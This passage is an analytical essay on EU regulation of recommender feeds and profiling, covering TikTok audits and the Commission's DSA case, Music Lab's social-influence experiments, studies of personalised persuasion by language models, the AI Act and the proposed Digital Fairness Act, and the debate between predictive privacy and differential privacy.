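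TikTok called these tests unscientific. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) reports its objections that the tests used between three and nine accounts, that sessions lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and that Global Witness neither repeated the trials nor had a control group. TikTok also said that the testers' own actions had probably influenced the results. That is a fair objection to presenting the figures as a newcomer's feed, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the tilt, since the actions were balanced. Global Witness replied that its method was the best available while TikTok refused to explain how it ranks political content.

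*TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes how Global Witness changed the design for the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. It created eight TikTok accounts, one for every combination of age (18 or 39), gender and political leaning. Each account acquired its leaning by lingering on selected videos, then searched for "Sachsen-Anhalt". For two weeks before the vote, each one opened 25 recommended videos a day and stayed 30 seconds on any that an AI model linked to German politics or the state.

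Seven of the eight accounts received more right-wing than left-wing posts. The right-leaning 18-year-old man saw 64 right-wing posts and 9 left-wing ones. The left-leaning 18-year-old man also saw more right-wing posts, 15 to 9. The exception was the left-leaning 18-year-old woman, who saw 3 right-wing posts and 19 left-wing ones.

Global Witness's headline was about far-right content, but its "right" category included the centre-right CDU, the liberal FDP and the BSW, which split off from the Left party. The CDU and the AfD had come first and second in the state's previous election, in 2021, so a feed that exactly matched those vote shares would also have leaned right by this measure.

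A system that inferred politics from gender would produce something like the contrast between the two left-leaning 18-year-olds, but one account of each kind is too few to establish that TikTok does this. The 30-second pauses also influenced later recommendations, so a few chance videos on the first day could have led to a large difference by the fourteenth. Global Witness did not run an untrained account, which might have shown what TikTok recommends to a user who has shown no political leaning.

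### Feeds in order of time

A platform can also do without predictions by showing the newest posts first. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested this during the 2020 US election campaign (*Science*, 2023). They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months and left a comparison group on the usual ranking.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

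The drop in time spent is good evidence that ranking by predicted interest holds people's attention. The rise in untrustworthy content suggests that the usual ranking had been keeping some of it away from people, which counts against the view that a feed without profiling is healthier. The comparison may come out differently today because Facebook has since changed its ranking. The title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates that news became less visible there.

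*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared Twitter's two feeds in February 2023. The chronological feed contained only accounts that the participants followed. The engagement-ranked feed contained about 3,900 accounts that they did not follow and 3,400 that they did. It showed left-leaning accounts less often than their follower counts would predict, and right-leaning accounts more often.

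Neither study provides much evidence about newcomers. A chronological feed depends on a list of people and pages the user follows, which is already a small history, and someone who follows none would see an empty page. Neither study compared a single popularity list for everybody with a feed adjusted for age, country and phone, which would be a more useful experiment for newcomers.

### The Commission's case against the loop

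The European Commission's latest action against TikTok concerns what the feed recommends once people are no longer new to it. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act. It said that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. For example, if somebody repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" (press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026).

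Officials told reporters that they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). A clip about what somebody eats in a day may do no harm by itself, but the officials objected to chains of hundreds or thousands of similar clips, which they believe damage people's mental health.

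A first guess can hardly cause that kind of harm on its own, because the repetition comes from the person's own history. But the guess helps decide who enters the loop.

The Commission drew on TikTok's internal documents and on about 20,000 videos, which it analysed with psychologists and psychiatrists. It says TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess such risks diligently and take effective measures against them. The Commission thinks TikTok did neither properly.

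It also found that TikTok's techniques for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Outside researchers have started testing the same controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) copies a test account after an initial run so that it can compare the controls from the same starting point. It cautions that even a change researchers can detect may fall short of what users expect.

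The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want to see instead of on viewing time. It also wants simpler controls and regular testing of the recommender (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). None of this would necessarily require TikTok to hold less data. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews. It can now examine the evidence and respond, and the procedure has no fixed deadline. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

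The Commission keeps its exact test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, so outsiders cannot check its results. Independent tests have had similar results. *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (Amnesty International, 2025) reports that teenage test accounts in France that engaged with mental-health videos were shown videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours. These accounts had already shown an interest, so the result supports the Commission's account of the loop but does not show what TikTok recommends to a newcomer.

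### What scripted accounts cannot show

A scripted account behaves far more consistently than a person, who gets bored, or finishes a video and regrets it. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave each account an interest and then followed its feed for 15 days, aiming for an hour a day. A program decided which videos fitted the account's interest, and the account skipped the others after a second or two. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots with an interest in gaming, food or both watched about 500 videos a day. These audits are good at measuring how a feed responds to a given pattern of behaviour, but they cannot measure how many people behave that way or how they feel afterwards.

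Platforms also have information that testers do not control. Resetting a phone clears its old searches, but the app can still detect the phone's model, language and internet address. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* routed its bots through American servers and used software to make them harder to detect. If TikTok had recognised them anyway and served them a different feed, the researchers might never have noticed.

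*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. Eltaher and colleagues attribute this to changes in the algorithms, the app's design and what is popular. Their literature review describes a 2021 test in which five TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old girls saw no weight-loss videos among 600. A year later, another group reported that TikTok showed simulated teenagers eating-disorder content within eight minutes. The accounts may have behaved differently, or TikTok may have changed, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

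TikTok itself could find out, because it runs controlled experiments on real users. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had designed changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users, which included Nasca. Comparing that group with everyone else would reveal far more about the loop than eight scripted accounts can. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Ströbele Romero notes that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that this access does not really work at TikTok and some other platforms.

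## Experiments on influencing people without their data

Researchers outside TikTok cannot run experiments on its feed, but several teams have built small services and recruited volunteers to test how far a service can influence people without using any data about them. The answer matters for data minimisation, because limiting what a company knows about people protects them from its influence only if the influence depends on that knowledge.

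### A music site with eight histories

The best-known of these experiments is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", where they saw only the downloads made in their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so later differences between the worlds came from chance and from visitors' reactions to each other's choices.

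The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. To measure a song's unpredictability, they averaged the differences in its share between every pair of worlds. A song with 10% of the downloads in one world, 2% in another and 3% in a third would score (8 + 7 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 5 percentage points.

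In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and a song's success varied more from world to world than between random halves of that group. In the second version, the site listed the songs in one column, with the most downloaded at the top, and success became more unequal and less predictable. The songs that were most popular among people who saw no counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result.

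The ranked list both made the counts more noticeable and put the leading songs where everybody would look first. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that the counts affected which songs people chose to play. Once people had played a song, the counts made no material difference to whether they downloaded it, so the site influenced what people tried much more than what they liked.

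The Music Lab site influenced visitors' choices without using any data about them, and it needed to keep only the download totals for 48 songs. The experiment is also evidence against treating popularity ranking as a neutral alternative, which most laws on profiling still allow, because which videos are at the top depends partly on what happened to catch on early.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' download counts, so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular, and showed the false counts to some of 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Participants downloaded fewer songs overall when they saw the false counts.

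That recovery supports a more hopeful view of herd behaviour. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a substantial number of people may resist the crowd and choose the better option, which gives others a reason to do the same until that option takes the lead. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises an experiment on a real website, in which Muchnik and colleagues gave a false first vote to some of more than 100,000 new comments. A false up-vote brought more up-votes, while a false down-vote brought more votes of both kinds, which roughly cancelled out. Readers therefore resisted unfair criticism better than unfair praise.

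Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons. An honest download count isn't manipulation, because other listeners' choices are a reason, though a weak one, to try a song. The inverted counts were manipulation, and showing them required no more data about the visitor than showing the honest ones.

### Arguments written for one person

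A language model can write a different message for each reader, whereas a download count is the same for everyone. Many people have feared that this would make microtargeting, or tailoring messages to a person or small group, cheap and powerful.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailored political messages on 8,587 Americans, using the July 2023 version of GPT-4. Participants first gave facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, job and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each supporting a position on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. Some participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their facts, some got one tailored to wrong facts, and some got a general one. A control group got no message.

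General messages raised support for the position by 6.20 percentage points compared with the control group, tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between general and tailored messages could be due to chance, although tailored messages did significantly worse on two of the four issues. Tailoring with nine facts worked about as well as tailoring with one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one.

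Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that a good argument may work on most people, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe and fall back on stereotypes. When critics warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, writing in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had never concluded that AI cannot make personalised persuasion more effective.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find that personal information could make GPT-4 more persuasive. Their 900 participants each debated a question, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people would agree more with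 their opponent's side were 81.2% higher after debating GPT-4 with these facts than after debating a human without them. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't measure how much the personal data helped. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, so adding them raised the odds by a further 49% or so (1.812 ÷ 1.219). The original paper reported this increase as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The true effect could be anywhere from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The six facts may well have helped, perhaps a lot, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

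### Personal data against the other levers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, a sample large enough to detect very small effects. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

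The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways. Some models received the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In later experiments, the models also received nine other details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

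The table shows how much some other changes added.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 points |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
| A reward model, added to open-source chatbots | 2.32 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different training | 3.50 points |

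The reward model is a second program that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations with other people. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The reward model added much less, about 0.63 points, to commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

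These gains came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, about 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains, because one model that was told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion depended instead on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims apparently gets more of them wrong.

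More recent work has not settled the question. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers compose appeals for cancer charities. They sorted readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and offered each reader ten cents to keep or give away. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the only effect they found was that appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse. In the second, with 642, tailored appeals did better than general ones. The appeals were written in advance, so a charity could use this method on a newcomer with just those four facts about them.

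*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. Some chatbots had summaries of the earlier conversations, some had a profile from a survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did, however, change how people shared information and sought advice.

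### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The largest figure, Salvi and colleagues' 81.2%, combines the effect of tailoring with GPT-4's advantage over human debaters. Sample size explains more of the disagreement. Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant effect of tailoring, but their published results imply a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so their study could not have detected a gain as small as the 0.43 points found in the larger study.

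The type of personal data may also matter. Most of the experiments above used demographic and political facts, but some of the clearest positive results come from messages that match people's personalities. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's messages worked better in marketing, politics and health when they suited the reader's psychological traits. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political adverts were more effective when they matched the reader's personality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also argues for using psychological traits over demographic ones.

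Researchers also measure different outcomes. Readers may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. Some of the positive results on personality rest partly on readers' ratings of the messages.

In the tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot without a profile still read everything the participant typed, which may have included their main objection. A profile adds less once the person has explained their view. If the service can identify the user, those messages are personal data, so a chatbot that starts without personal data soon has some. What participants reveal in conversation can't explain the weak results for single written messages, because the model saw no replies.

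On this evidence, a rule that stopped chatbots from using personal profiles would only slightly reduce their ability to change political opinions. The reduction might be larger if companies held reliable personality profiles.

### From arguments to feeds

The reward model resembles a recommender system. It learns from other people's reactions, scores several candidates and shows the person the one with the highest predicted effect. A feed that ranks videos by expected watch time does the same with thousands of videos instead of a dozen replies. The 56,283 conversations correspond to the 10,000 earlier users of the video app.

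Personal data matter much more for choosing a video than for writing an argument. Most people respond to a good argument in broadly similar ways, whereas their tastes in films and hobbies vary widely. That is why knowing a single film someone had liked helped Kusano and colleagues' recommenders far more than knowing demographic facts did. A feed can also find people who are already inclined to watch dieting videos and keep showing them more, without having to change anyone's mind.

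The persuasion experiments assigned messages at random, so they measured the benefit of tailoring a message to its reader but not the benefit of choosing whom to send it to. Austrian Post sold its party ratings so that buyers could choose recipients. A party that sends the same leaflet only to likely supporters gains from personal data even if tailoring the text would add nothing.

The experiments also paid people to read or talk for a few minutes. A feed has to hold people's attention without paying them, but it can reach them every day for years. Small effects might accumulate over that time or fade. In the larger study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

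Music Lab is closer to a real feed because it showed people a list of items and recorded what they picked. It had only 48 songs, and visitors could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues therefore expected social influence to be stronger in real markets. The experiment can't show how harmful that influence is, because trying the wrong song does little harm.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

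If a service can influence people without knowing them, a rule against manipulation has to cover methods as well as data. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, does this for AI systems by banning those that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

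Neither ban mentions personal data. Both protect members of a group as well as individuals, and both apply if the system distorts behaviour, even if the company did not intend it to. A company whose system exploited lonely pensioners could not defend itself by showing that it had stored no data about them.

These bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For the ban on manipulative techniques, it must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. Showing a newcomer one dieting video would clearly not meet these conditions. A feed that steered thousands of 13-year-olds towards extreme diets might, but an authority would have to show that the system exploited their age and that significant harm was likely.

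The chatbots in the persuasion experiments would mostly fall outside the ban too. A chatbot that persuades people with accurate facts gives them reasons. One that gets a third of its facts wrong is more troubling, but if the errors are a by-product of making more claims, its operator can deny using a purposefully deceptive technique. Music Lab's counter probably wouldn't qualify as an AI system, since it only added up downloads and sorted a list.

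### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add a chapter on digital services. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

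Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, whatever data the company used, if any. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with a website or app. The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list.

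Article 10 could apply to some feeds as well as shops. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision under the proposal. A design that tricks people into watching for longer could therefore distort their economic behaviour even if they buy nothing. It is less clear whether the order of videos is part of an "interface", and a court might treat it as content instead.

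Articles 12 and 13, by contrast, depend on profiling as the GDPR defines it. Article 12 would ban adverts that rely on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Online platforms are exempt where the Digital Services Act already imposes the same ban. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that rely on profiling and are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

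The table applies these articles to an online shop.

| Practice | Article 10 | Articles 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sales figures | Banned, because they deceive | Do not apply |
| A list ranked by true sales | Allowed | Do not apply |
| A diet advert for a newcomer, chosen by region, phone type and hour | Probably allowed | Banned only if the shop knows the newcomer is a minor, or uses sensitive data |
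| A higher price for newcomers in that segment | Probably allowed | Banned only if harm is likely and the shop knows the newcomer is a minor or vulnerable |

Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This is sensible for data minimisation, but it favours traders who know little about their customers. A shop that has tracked someone for five years may be reasonably certain that they are 15, while a shop serving a newcomer rarely will be, so it could show the newcomer the same advert without the ban applying.

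### The missing ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. Article 12 leaves this out. A trader who infers that someone has an eating disorder and shows them adverts for appetite suppressants would probably still breach Article 12, because the inference concerns health. But debt, grief and loneliness are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so a lender could use profiling to find adults who are short of money and advertise expensive loans to them without breaching Article 12.

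Such a lender might still breach the general ban on unfair practices, which takes account of vulnerable consumers. The proposal redefines vulnerability to include any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this because people can become vulnerable through their circumstances, not only through age or disability.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises EDRi, is much less satisfied. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* argues that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect such states from behaviour. Many of these states would not be serious enough to meet the new definition. The criticism seems right for adverts that catch people at a bad moment. But a stricter rule would be hard to apply, because nearly everyone is sometimes tired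 or worried, and a trader who uses no personal data cannot tell who is at any given time.

Domínguez de Olazábal also objects to Article 17, which would mostly require companies to let users turn off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off until the user chose them. EDRi's adviser nonetheless welcomes the list of banned designs, since years of case-by-case assessment had not stopped companies from using them.

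Before the proposal, EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) called for more direct limits on data, through action against unfair profiling and surveillance advertising and a ban on making people pay for privacy. Article 12 does little of this, because it mainly extends existing limits on platforms to other traders. Music Lab and the persuasion experiments suggest that even a complete ban on profiling would leave much of the influence in place, so Article 10 may be more important.

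Companies' lawyers worried that the Digital Fairness Act would duplicate existing law. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act a necessary safeguard or unnecessary duplication* observed that the Commission was preparing more changes to consumer law while recent ones were still becoming established. The concern is reasonable for practices that are already illegal, such as misleading consumers with invented sales figures. It is weaker for Article 10 as a whole, because the Digital Services Act does not cover manipulative designs on an ordinary shop's website, and authorities currently have to prove that such designs are unfair under more general rules.

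## The proposal to protect people from predictions made with other people's data

The Digital Fairness Act would restrict some adverts and prices that depend on profiling, but companies could still train the models that make the predictions. In *Predictive privacy* (2023), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls for the law to control those models too. He argues that a company can violate someone's privacy by guessing something personal about them, even if it never stole or leaked any data. Many computer scientists who work on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting the people in a dataset, reject this use of the word "privacy".

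### Predictive privacy and the prediction gap

Under Mühlhoff's first definition, a company violates a person's or group's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about them "without their knowledge or against their will" and the prediction could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, so an employer who rejects an applicant because a model predicts a disposition to depression violates the applicant's predictive privacy even if the model is wrong.

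The word "or" makes this definition broad. It covers a newcomer who would have welcomed the video app's guess but did not know about it. In the article's abstract, Mühlhoff writes "and" instead, which would limit the violation to predictions that are both secret and unwanted.

His second definition calls for protecting the community against the predictive capacities of large data processors, which he calls "prediction power". A company has this power as soon as it has a suitable model, even before it has scored anyone. The second definition is therefore more useful as a goal for legislators than as a right that an individual could enforce in court.

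Mühlhoff also objects to the reasoning behind individual predictions. A study may find that smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. Someone who concludes that Alice is more likely to develop cancer because she smokes has gone from a finding about a population to a prediction about one person. He calls this step the prediction gap and describes it as a bet that traditional statistics does not justify. The video app takes this step when it uses a 30% share to put a dieting video at the top of one newcomer's feed, and Austrian Post took it when it assigned named people the party ratings of their marketing groups.

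Mühlhoff is right that companies often drop the uncertainty, since "high" in Austrian Post's files looked much more certain than the polls it was based on. But it seems too strong to say that the step from a group statistic to a prediction about one person has no justification. If a doctor knows only that a patient smokes, the cancer rate among smokers is a sensible estimate of her risk, and ignoring it would serve her worse. Bayesian statistics routinely assigns probabilities to single cases, and Mühlhoff connects its growing influence with the prediction gap. His better argument is that people are treated according to how strangers behaved, usually without any say in it.

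### How one person's consent affects others

Mühlhoff illustrates this with Facebook in *The Predictive Privacy Project*. If 5% of its 2.8 billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles, Facebook has 140 million examples that link orientation to the pages people "like". That is plenty to train a model that can estimate the orientation of nearly everyone else, including people who deliberately left it off their profiles. Mühlhoff concludes that users who agree to share their data are also deciding for others.

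For any single user, this is barely true, because one person's departure hardly changes a figure like the dieting segment's 30%. Mühlhoff acknowledges that consent affects strangers only when many people give it. He hopes people will learn to see their own data as a possible harm to others, but a few thousand careful users would hardly change what a large platform can predict. Changing what the platform may do with everyone's data would be far more effective.

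### What Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would change in the law

Mühlhoff proposes several changes to data-protection law:

- The law should treat inferred information like recorded information, whether or not it is correct. California's privacy law already counts inferences about a consumer's preferences and behaviour as personal information.
- Purpose limitation should cover large anonymised datasets and trained models. Companies could use such data only for approved purposes, such as health research or spam filtering.
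- Consent should not be enough when a company combines one person's data with other people's or uses it to train a predictive model.
- Groups that a model affects should be able to demand information about it and have it corrected or deleted, including through class actions.

The second change partly responds to a loophole. According to Mühlhoff, a company can satisfy a request to erase personal data by anonymising them. It can then train models on the anonymised data for any purpose, although the person who asked for erasure probably expected the company to stop using the data.

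*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), by Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, sets out purpose limits in more detail. In its example, psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer anonymised medical records and voice recordings, and researchers use these to train a model that predicts depression or anxiety disorders from a person's voice. If the model is anonymous, the researchers can sell it to an insurance company, which could run it on calls to its telephone hotline. The GDPR would apply once the insurer scored a caller, but applicants who refused consent would probably not get a policy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to stop the insurer from getting the model.

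Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, people could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. A matching rule would cover datasets, because the insurer might instead obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Anyone training a model would have to prove why the data were originally collected and keep to that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised data with insurers.

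Developers would also have to assess how others might misuse a model, including in ways they did not intend. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model with an authority, which would list it in a public database. They would need the authority's permission to publish such a model openly. The authority could instead require "hosted access", which lets outsiders query a model without obtaining a copy.

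Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that these limits would help research, because patients are more likely to volunteer if they trust that their recordings will not end up with an insurer. This is plausible, though they do not measure the effect. Putting the burden of proof on whoever trains the model is also sensible, since an authority could then act against a company that has no record of where its data came from.

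The limits would protect the newcomer to the video app much less, because the app can list recommendations to future users as one of its purposes. The rule would stop the app from selling its model to a life insurer, but it would not stop the dieting score.

It is also unclear how strict the rule would be. One of its definitions allows only the original purposes, but elsewhere Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier speak of "compatible" purposes, the GDPR's looser test. A strict rule might prevent a hospital from adapting the voice model to detect dementia. It would also be very hard to apply to general-purpose language models, because people wrote the training text for many different reasons. A loose rule would let companies argue about compatibility, as they already do under the GDPR.

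### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is meant to let researchers learn about a population without exposing the people in the data. It applies to a procedure *M* that takes a dataset and produces a result with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

for every set of possible results *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only by one person's data. The number ε limits how much one person can change the probabilities, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and it can be zero.

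If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^ε is about 1.105. For example, if a study without Mary's data has a 50% chance of producing a result that leads an insurer to raise premiums, the chance with her data must be between about 45% and 55%.

The video app could meet this standard by adding random noise to its counts. This example assumes that the size of the segment, 2,000 people, is public. With ε at 0.1, a common method (the Laplace mechanism) adds an error of 10 people on average and under 30 about 95% of the time. The noisy count of interested users would therefore usually fall between 570 and 630, or 28.5% to 31.5% of the segment. Nobody could confidently tell from two such counts whether one departing user was interested, but the newcomer's score would still be about 30%.

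The protection weakens as the app releases more figures. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so a hundred figures at 0.1 each would give a total of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. Dwork and Roth warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. Their standard example also shows why the protection doesn't help the newcomer.

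### The smoker's insurance premium

In an example from Dwork (2011), a study shows that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer that knows Mary smokes raises her premium. This happens whether or not Mary's data are in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding also helps her by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

Dwork and Roth accept that people now know more about the smoker and that he may be worse off. But they argue that the study did not leak his information, because it would have affected him in the same way if he had not taken part. Under differential privacy, the insurer's conclusion about him is therefore not a privacy violation.

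An older approach compares what someone could learn about a person before and after a data release. The problem, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), is that anything learned from the data would count as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

The argument became practical when the US Census Bureau planned to protect the 2020 census results with differential privacy. A team led by Kenny tested whether the protected data could still help predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate as those made with the 2010 data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

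Ten specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They compared the team's predictor to the link between smoking and cancer, which researchers established before today's 40-year-old smokers were born. They wrote, "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." They also pointed out that a voter's predicted ethnicity can change when the voter moves house, so in their view the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not the individual.

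### Real disagreements and disagreements about a word

The dispute is partly about what "privacy" means. Both sides accept that other people's data can raise Mary's premium and that this may harm her. Dwork and Roth use "privacy" for protection against the effects of taking part in a dataset, while Mühlhoff extends it to cover predictions made about a person. Someone could accept Dwork and Roth's definition and still support a law that bans higher premiums for smokers, as a matter of fairness in insurance.

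Mühlhoff also accepts that differential privacy addresses a real threat, which he calls re-identification. In the 1990s Massachusetts released hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants without names or addresses, and Latanya Sweeney still identified the governor's. Bun and colleagues say the method used to protect the 2010 census was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. Rules about predictions would not replace protection against re-identification.

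The two sides disagree about the freedom to learn general facts. Under Mühlhoff's proposal, researchers would need an approved purpose even to look for patterns in anonymised data, and might need permission before building a predictive model. The specialists' warning about science applies directly to these restrictions, but it is much less convincing as a defence of using a general fact against one person. Mary's higher insurance premium concerns her in particular, even though the link between smoking and cancer is a general fact. The Austrian courts made a similar distinction when they held that a party rating was personal data once the company attached it to a named person.

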